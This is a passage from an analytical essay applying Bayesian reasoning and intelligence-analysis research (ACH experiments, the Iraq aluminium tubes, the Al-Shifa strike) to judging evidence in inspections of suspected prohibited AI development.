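If the gain is worth 19 times the penalty, this comes to 95%. Deterrence depends on what the violator believes the gain and the probability of capture to be, so Parshall advises a higher target where a violator expects great benefits. A government that expected superintelligence to give it lasting dominance might value success at far more than 99 times any penalty, especially if success would let it escape punishment. No realistic amount of inspection would deter it, though inspectors might still catch it.

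Unlike a secret warning sign, random inspections keep their value when everybody knows about them, because a violator who has read the inspection plan still doesn't know which sites the inspectors will visit.

But the table assumes that inspectors always recognise a hidden cluster when they visit it. If they recognised only half, they would need twice as many visits. With the original number of visits, a programme designed for 95% detection would achieve a little under 80%, and a clean result would lower a 20% probability of a hidden cluster only to about 5%. Parshall's method also requires trustworthy meter data, which a government can get at home but may not get from a rival.

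### When a theory explains every result

In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer warns analysts not to dismiss deception just because they see no sign of it, since good deception leaves little evidence. A lack of evidence for a hypothesis does not disprove it, so analysts should keep the possibility of deception open at least until a systematic search has found nothing.

The opposite mistake is to treat a lack of evidence as proof of skilled deception. American analysts made both mistakes about Iraq. In November 1990 they had detected no coordinated nuclear weapons programme and judged that Iraq would probably not have a weapon until the late 1990s. After the Gulf War they discovered that Iraq had been much closer. According to *Case Study*, this experience led some analysts to regard contrary information as further evidence of concealment.

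In 2002 most US agencies believed that Iraq was buying high-strength aluminium tubes for centrifuges to enrich uranium. The tubes had exactly the same dimensions and material as those in conventional rockets that Iraq had declared to inspectors in 1996. When Iraq said that the new tubes were also for rockets, analysts called this a cover story. The commission concluded that the analysts had built a theory that "almost could not be disproved". After the war, investigators found that rockets were the best explanation for the tubes, and that Iraq had not tried to restart its nuclear weapons programme after 1991.

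The analysts were right to consider deception, but they should not have counted the match with the rockets as evidence for centrifuges. Suppose the match had a probability of 0.9 if the tubes were for rockets, and 0.1 if they were for centrifuges and Iraq was not disguising their purpose. The likelihood ratio of centrifuges to rockets is then 0.11. If Iraq might have chosen rocket-sized tubes as a disguise, the 0.1 might rise to 0.5, and the ratio to 0.56. The match is then weaker evidence against centrifuges, but it still favours rockets because the ratio is below 1.

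Finding a trace and finding none can't both favour the same hypothesis. If a violator is more likely than an innocent owner to leave a trace, then finding none must favour innocence. An analyst who finds a clean site suspicious, on the theory that violators scrub their sites and ordinary owners leave a mess, would have to treat a trace as reassuring. To avoid counting both results as evidence of a violation, analysts can write down before a search which result would lower the probability of one, and by how much.

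Skilled concealment also needs its own prior probability. *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses* suggests estimating it from the deceiver's point of view, by considering motive, opportunity, means, costs and benefits. Suppose 5% of owners are violators, and one violator in five could hide a cluster from any search. The prior probability of a perfectly hidden violation is then 1%. If a search that would catch all the other violators finds nothing, that probability rises only to 1.04%, because almost all owners who pass the search are innocent.

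### When refusing an inspection is telling

Iraq had also repeatedly obstructed UN inspectors, which made it look as if it had something to hide. In a January 2006 review obtained by the National Security Archive (2012), the CIA blamed analysts for not examining this behaviour from Iraq's point of view. According to a National Security Archive briefing book (2013), Saddam Hussein told the FBI in captivity that he had lied about his weapons to keep Iran uncertain and deterred. A prisoner's account of his own motives is weak evidence, but this motive is plausible because Iraq needed to reassure the United States and frighten Iran at the same time, while both were watching.

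Yoder's argument about honest states also applies to innocent AI developers, which have more ordinary secrets to protect. An honest developer will refuse an inspection that could expose secrets worth more to it than being trusted. Suppose being trusted is worth $5 million to a developer and an inspection would cost it $8 million in lost secrets. It will refuse, as a violator would, so inspectors learn nothing from the refusal. If the inspectors can cut that cost to $2 million by looking at less, the honest developer will accept, while a violator that expects to lose far more by being caught will still refuse.

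A refusal is therefore stronger evidence of a violation when the offer already protects the secrets the developer says it is worried about. In the earlier example, 95% of violators and 80% of innocent owners would refuse a full inspection, a ratio of about 1.2. Suppose the inspectors offer only to count the chips, and 80% of violators but 15% of innocent owners refuse. The ratio is then 5.3, and a refusal raises the probability of prohibited work from 5% to 22%. The refusal would be weaker evidence if the number of chips were itself a military secret.

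When most innocent owners refuse inspection, agreeing to one can be stronger evidence than refusing. In the figures for a full inspection, 5% of violators and 20% of innocent owners agree, so agreement has a ratio of 0.25 and lowers a 5% probability of a violation to 1.3% before the inspectors arrive. But this works only while violators fear inspection. If 20% of violators agreed because they were confident of fooling the inspectors, agreement and refusal would both have a ratio of 1.

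## Whether analysts can judge diagnosticity

All three views depend on analysts being able to compare how likely a sign is if the work is prohibited with how likely it is if the work is civilian. A sceptic has to notice that ordinary developers have large clusters too. Anyone who adds up weak signs has to make the comparison dozens of times with little error. Rules make the comparison easier, but analysts still have to make it. An analyst who asks only whether a violator would leave a cluster undeclared will miss the effect of a registration law. Psychologists have tested this skill since the 1970s, with mostly discouraging results.

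### Looking up the wrong half of the comparison

In 1979 four psychologists at Bowling Green State University named a common mistake pseudodiagnosticity. People choose information that can't distinguish between two hypotheses, even when information that can is equally available, and then draw a conclusion from it. The overwhelming majority of their subjects did this. Doherty, Schiavo and colleagues (1981), in *The influence of feedback and diagnostic data on pseudodiagnosticity*, repeated the experiment with 167 psychology students and tried to correct the mistake.

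The students imagined they were divers who had found a pot with a wide mouth and a curved handle. The pot came from either Coral Island or Shell Island, which had registered about 1,000 pots each. Stickers hid the percentage of each island's pots that had each feature, and the students could peel off two before deciding. These were the figures for the first pot.

| | Coral Island | Shell Island |
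|---|---|---|
| Wide mouth | 61% | 66% |
| Curved handle | 52% | 58% |

The only useful choice is to look up the same feature for both islands. Either feature favours Shell, by a ratio of about 1.1. Students who look up both features for Coral learn that most of its pots have a wide mouth and most have a curved handle. Both figures are higher for Shell, but these students don't see that, so Coral sounds like a good match.

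Only 20% of the 87 students in the control group chose a useful pair for the first pot. They heard the right answer after each of four pots, but only 33% chose a useful pair for the last one. The other 67% all named an island, but they had no option to answer "can't tell", so their choice of what to look up is the clearer mistake.

Hearing the right answer could reinforce the mistake when a student had guessed correctly. Of the control students who chose useless figures for the third pot, 41 named the right island by luck, and all 41 chose useless figures again for the fourth. An analyst who clears AI sites for poor reasons could likewise keep doing so, because most sites are civilian and the clearances would usually be correct.

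The other 80 students had to peel off a third sticker after hearing the answer, so they always saw one complete comparison. The share choosing a useful pair rose from 26% for the first pot to 71% for the last. But of the students in both groups who ended up with the right approach, only 38% could explain it.

An analyst who learns that 95% of violators post guards and 60% have very large clusters has done the equivalent of looking up two figures for Coral Island. More research on violators would not show how common either feature is among ordinary developers. The third sticker suggests an easy remedy, which is to require an estimate for ordinary developers beside every estimate for violators.

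### Testing ACH on a battleship explosion

Heuer's Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH) should prevent this mistake, because an analyst who works across a row of the matrix has to consider every hypothesis. American and British government handbooks recommend ACH. Researchers have mostly tested whether ACH reduces confirmation bias, the tendency to seek evidence for a favoured hypothesis or give it too much weight.

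*Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (Cheikes, Brown and colleagues, 2004) reports a test of ACH at MITRE, an American research organisation. The results also appeared in a journal in 2008. The 24 participants were employees of a large research company, and half had worked as intelligence analysts. They had to explain the 1989 explosion in a gun turret on the battleship USS Iowa. Possible causes were a crew member ramming the powder bags in too hard, a spark from friction, and a device planted by the gun captain.

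Participants read 60 items of evidence in four rounds and divided 100 points among the explanations after each round. Twelve learned ACH and filled in a matrix as they read, while the other 12 rated the evidence only at the end. If people judge evidence fairly, their confidence in an explanation should not affect how strongly they think the next items support it. The table shows the correlation between that confidence and the support they saw in the next items, where higher figures mean more bias.

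| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| All participants | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| No experience of analysis | 0.19 | 0.77 |
| Experienced analysts | 0.30 | 0.18 |

ACH greatly reduced the bias among people without experience. The differences in the other two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Participants very rarely read evidence against an explanation as evidence for it, or the reverse. More often, they gave extra weight to evidence for the explanation they already preferred. This error affects the size of the likelihood ratio but not its direction.

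The subgroups had only five or seven people each, so the result for beginners needs a larger test. The experiment also can't show whether ACH makes conclusions more accurate, because nobody has conclusively established why the gun exploded.

### Fifty British analysts

Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, later ran an experiment using a task with a right answer. They randomly assigned 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation, who had an average of 14 months' experience, to two groups of 25. One group had half a day of ACH training and used the method, while the other could work however it liked.

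The analysts had to decide which of four fictitious tribes a captured man belonged to. The tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. The analysts knew what percentage of each tribe had each of 12 features, such as speaking a certain language, and which of those features the man had. If the features are independent within each tribe, Bayes' theorem gives probabilities of 8%, 15%, 46% and 31% that he belonged to each tribe, in the same order. The third tribe is therefore the most likely, although the fourth is the largest.

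The last three rows of the table come from a questionnaire that the analysts filled in after the task.

| | With ACH | Without ACH |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the most likely tribe | 36% | 33% |
| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 12% | 52% |
| Took account of diagnosticity | 80% | 32% |
| Average total of the four probabilities (should be 100%) | 177% | 154% |
| Average error in each probability | 26 points | 21 points |
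| Correlation between how useful analysts rated each feature and how useful it was | 0.68 | 0.17 |

Someone choosing a tribe at random would be right 25% of the time, so neither group did well. The differences in the probability totals and errors could be due to chance, but chance is unlikely to explain the difference in the use of population shares. ACH has no step for prior probabilities, and the training seems to have led analysts to ignore priors printed on the page.

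The last row shows the best result for ACH in any of these experiments. Analysts who used it were much better at recognising which features were diagnostic. But it didn't make their conclusions more accurate, and it doesn't seem to have helped them use the evidence they identified. Among analysts who didn't use ACH, those who rated the features well also tended to give better probabilities, but there was almost no such relationship among ACH users.

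### Vaguer evidence and different layouts

Real reports rarely give exact percentages, so Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave verbal evidence to 227 Canadian graduates, who were not analysts. In each of six cases, participants judged whether a graffiti suspect was a gang member or a street artist. They had a background check, in which one answer was described as "likely" or "highly likely", and claims from two informants with official reliability grades. Each participant had first said what probability these words and grades implied, so the researchers could calculate what that person should conclude.

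ACH gave no advantage on any measure. Both groups drew much weaker conclusions than their own figures justified. Their answers should have averaged 33 percentage points away from 50–50, but averaged only 13 after the researchers adjusted each pair of probabilities to total 100%. The cases also came in mirror-image pairs, with the gang member and the street artist swapped, so the probabilities should have swapped too. They were off by an average of 22 points with ACH and 18 without, a difference that chance could only just explain.

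ACH users also gave weight to claims from informants who were as likely to be wrong as right, which should get no weight. The users' marks gave such a claim about 30% of the weight of one that was certainly true, so three of them could nearly cancel out a certainly true claim. Karvetski and Mandel didn't measure this in the group without ACH, which may have made the same mistake.

They also cite a 2019 experiment in which ACH failed to reduce confirmation bias or the influence of the order in which people read the evidence. The experiment tested the version taught to British intelligence staff, on a case adapted from the pre-war intelligence on Iraq. But its sample gave it only about a 45% chance of detecting a medium-sized benefit. The probability of finding no significant effect would therefore be 0.55 if ACH had such a benefit and 0.95 if it had none, a ratio of 0.58, which is less than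 three decibans of evidence against ACH.

Even the layout of Heuer's matrix, which puts the hypotheses across the top, may be a poor choice. In research published in 2024, psychologists gave 161 staff and students at a British university the same evidence, already marked as consistent or inconsistent with each of two hypotheses. Some saw it in Heuer's layout, some in a matrix with the hypotheses down the side, and some as plain text. Only the group that saw the hypotheses down the side clearly avoided relying on supporting evidence alone.

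The same researchers gave similar problems to 62 Dutch military analysts and officer cadets without telling them to use ACH. About two thirds weighed the evidence for and against each hypothesis, 19% counted only supporting evidence, and 15% counted only contrary evidence, as ACH prescribes. Nearly all of those who weighed both kinds changed their answer when the credibility of the evidence changed, but only a third of those who counted contrary evidence alone did so. That last group had only nine people, but the result still casts doubt on the assumption that analysts need a special technique to stop them from ignoring contrary evidence.

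### How a matrix loses information

The way ACH combines evidence may explain why better ratings of the evidence didn't lead to better answers. Suppose a sign has a probability of 0.9 if the work is prohibited and 0.3 if it is civilian. An analyst could reasonably mark it as consistent with both hypotheses, since an event with a 30% chance is hardly surprising, and then delete the row as useless. But the sign has a likelihood ratio of 3. An analyst who deleted five such signs, all independent, would discard evidence with a combined ratio of 243, which is enough to raise the probability of prohibited work from 5% to 93%.

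A numerical score doesn't necessarily solve this problem. In the scoring system that Karvetski and Mandel tested, which copies a widely used ACH program, a "very inconsistent" rating subtracts up to 4 points and an "inconsistent" rating up to 2. "Neutral", "consistent" and "very consistent" all score 0. A hypothesis that made the evidence almost certain therefore scores no better than one that has no bearing on it.

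The method in the British Ministry of Defence's handbook is closer to a likelihood ratio. As Dhami and colleagues describe it, analysts estimate how likely the evidence would be if each hypothesis were true, and score that likelihood from 0 to 4. But every probability below 10% scores 0. Flight tests that 1% of civilian owners run would score the same as tests that 0.1% run, although the rarer tests would be ten times stronger as evidence. Analysts then add up the scores, whereas probabilities have to be multiplied.

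Counting inconsistencies also leaves out the prior odds. Suppose two independent items count against the civilian hypothesis and one counts against the prohibited hypothesis, each by a ratio of 5. The matrix ranks prohibited work first because it has one inconsistency and civilian work has two. Together the three items favour prohibited work by a ratio of 5, but that raises a prior of 5% only to 21%, so the work is still probably civilian.

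Because each item of evidence has its own row in the matrix, an analyst can easily count the same information twice. Karvetski and Mandel describe another experiment from 2020 in which ACH users tended to treat two perfectly correlated facts as independent evidence. The tendency grew stronger when the researchers made the overlap more obvious. The researchers suspect that people saw a repeating pattern in the matrix and copied their marks from one row to the next. In an AI case, a large cluster and its power contract could take up two rows and be counted twice in the same way.

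The word "consistent" is ambiguous. One analyst might take it to mean the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, another the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, and a third only how well the two seem to match. For the guards at the data centre, the first probability was 95% and the second was 5.3%.

### The case for keeping the matrix

Defenders of ACH can object that these experiments are too tidy. In the tribe problem, the analysts had every hypothesis, every relevant fact and an exact percentage for each. At work, analysts have no such percentages, and their reports are incomplete, contradictory and sometimes deliberately misleading. ACH might help people keep track of evidence like that even if it does little for them in a tidy problem.

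Dhami and colleagues reply that the neat version should be easier for ACH, and they see no reason why ACH would start to help when the evidence is worse. The battleship experiment partly supports them. It had 60 items of evidence, including conflicting expert testimony, and ACH still didn't reduce bias among the experienced analysts.

The objection is stronger for Heuer's first step, listing the hypotheses. The experimenters supplied the list, so the results couldn't show whether ACH helps people think of explanations they would otherwise miss. Thinking of a missing explanation could matter more than careful scoring. In the earlier example of a contract clause that let an army take over a cluster, leaving out hedging as an explanation raised the estimated probability of prohibited work from 12% to 30%.

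Another argument for ACH is that it leaves an audit trail. A colleague can read the matrix, see which evidence the analyst considered, and find the cell where two people disagree. Heuer argued that this makes disagreements less personal. Dhami and colleagues found little research on the claim. In one study they cite, nine groups of three students used a collaborative version of ACH, and confirmation bias appeared in all nine groups.

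An audit trail is also less useful if it doesn't record how the analyst reached the conclusion. In the tribe experiment, nine of the 25 ACH users gave final answers that didn't match their own matrices. In the other group, 16 people showed their working clearly enough to check, and all of their answers matched it. Only one ACH user applied the scoring rule consistently to all the evidence.

But a reviewer could spot those nine mismatches only because the matrices existed. That is a good reason to write the reasoning down, but not a reason to score it as ACH does. A matrix with a probability in each cell, which Heuer allowed, would be just as easy to review and would let a colleague directly challenge the figure for ordinary developers.

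### What improved people's judgments

Short training in Bayesian reasoning has had better results. Karvetski and Mandel cite an experiment in which intelligence analysts estimated the probabilities of two hypotheses in each of eight problems and then chose between them. Only 53% always chose the hypothesis they had rated more probable. After training with diagrams called natural sampling trees, 83% did. These diagrams replace percentages with numbers of cases, as in the earlier count of guarded sites among 2,000 data centres.

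Dhami and colleagues list other ways to reduce confirmation bias. People dismiss unwelcome evidence less readily if they first imagine how they would have reacted had it pointed the other way. In another experiment, a video game measured players' bias and gave them feedback, and one session reduced their bias for at least two months.

Some errors can be corrected after the analyst has given an answer. Suppose an analyst gives probabilities of 60% for civilian work, 50% for hedging and 20% for prohibited work. These add up to 130%, but they should add up to 100% if exactly one of the three is true. The smallest adjustment that fixes the total is to subtract 10 points from each, giving 50%, 40% and 10%. Researchers made this kind of adjustment to the British analysts' answers in the tribe problem and then averaged the adjusted answers.

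The table compares the results with simple alternatives. The errors for equal probabilities and for population shares can be calculated from the figures in the problem.

| Source of the four probabilities | Average error |
|---|---|
| Random numbers | 33 points |
| Individual analysts, as answered | 23 points |
| Individual analysts, adjusted to total 100% | 15 points |
| 25% for every tribe | 13.5 points |
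| The tribes' shares of the population | 9.5 points |
| Average of all 50 analysts, adjusted | 9 points |

The adjustment removed about a third of the error, and averaging all 50 analysts' answers brought the total reduction to 61%. Most of the benefit of averaging came from the first two or three people, so even a small office could use it. Part of that benefit arises because averaging any scattered guesses pulls them towards 25% each, which happens to be fairly close to the right answers here. Averaging random numbers reduced the error by a similar amount. But unlike the random averages, the analysts' averages also ranked the tribes better as the group grew, so their answers contained some real information.

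A person who ignored all 12 features and answered with the population shares (the prior) would have done about as well as the average of 50 trained analysts. That person would have named the wrong tribe as the most likely, so the evidence did matter. But the prior was more useful than what most analysts drew from the evidence, and almost nine in ten ACH users didn't use the prior. In an AI case, analysts wouldn't be given the prior, so they would have to estimate it too.

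Averaging doesn't remove a mistake that everyone shares. If every analyst in an office compares a secretive commercial lab with universities, they will all overestimate the chance of a violation, and the average of their estimates will be too high as well. Colleagues who trained together and read the same reports are especially likely to share such mistakes. An outsider who knows how ordinary AI companies behave might improve the estimate more than ten more analysts would.

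### The soil sample from Al-Shifa

A mistaken comparison can have serious consequences outside the laboratory. On 20 August 1998, thirteen days after al-Qaeda bombed the US embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, American cruise missiles destroyed the Al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, Sudan. The US government said the factory was involved in making chemical weapons and had links to Osama bin Laden.

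The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent secretly collected near the factory. According to American officials, it contained EMPTA, a chemical used in one method of making the nerve agent VX. They said at first that EMPTA had no commercial use. If so, a civilian factory would have no reason to have any, and the likelihood ratio would be very large.

Others soon disputed the claim. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, which oversees the treaty banning such weapons, said EMPTA could have legitimate uses. Patents and scientific papers described some, though nobody identified a commercial product made with it. Critics also pointed out that EMPTA resembles a commercial pesticide, so a laboratory might have confused the two.

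Few people questioned the numerator, because a factory that made VX by this method might well leave EMPTA in the soil. People disagreed about how often a sample from an innocent factory would test positive. The table's figures are all illustrative, including the assumption that a sample from a guilty factory would test positive half the time.

| Assumption about innocent factories | Probability of a positive sample | Likelihood ratio | 5% becomes |
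|---|---|---|---|
| None has EMPTA, and one sample in 1,000 tests positive by mistake | 0.001 | 500 | 96% |
| One factory in 1,000 also has a lawful use for it | 0.002 | 250 | 93% |
| One sample in 20 tests positive by mistake | 0.05 | 10 | 34% |
| One factory in five has a pesticide that the test confuses with EMPTA | 0.20 | 2.5 | 12% |

Whether EMPTA had any commercial use, the subject of the public argument, matters far less than the probability of a false positive. A use that exists only in patents, or in one factory in 1,000, hardly changes the conclusion. The probability of a false positive limits the ratio even if no civilian factory uses the chemical. Contamination, a mislabelled bag, a dishonest agent or a laboratory error could all produce a positive result at an innocent site. A second sample, collected by someone else and tested in another laboratory, would have addressed most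 of these possibilities.

The US government had other intelligence about the factory, so its prior may have been well above 5%. With a prior of 30%, the probability of guilt would be 99.5% under the assumptions in the first row but only 52% under those in the last, which is a weak basis for destroying one of a poor country's main sources of medicine.

Later evidence did not settle the matter. A chemist working for the owner's lawyers found no EMPTA in samples from the ruins. If a real trace had a 50% chance of surviving the attack and turning up in those samples, finding none would halve the odds that it had been there. In 1999 the US government released the owner's frozen assets instead of defending the freeze in court. It may have had a weak case, or it may not have wanted to reveal its sources.

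An official could easily make the same kind of claim about AI, for example that no civilian company would fine-tune a model to follow missile launchers in satellite images. Suppose 40% of violators do this, along with 0.5% of civilian companies that analyse satellite images, perhaps to sell reports to newspapers. The ratio is 80, which raises a 5% probability of prohibited work to 81%. But if the evidence is an informant's report, and the informant also reports such training at 2% of the companies that don't do it, the ratio falls to about 17 and the probability to 47%.
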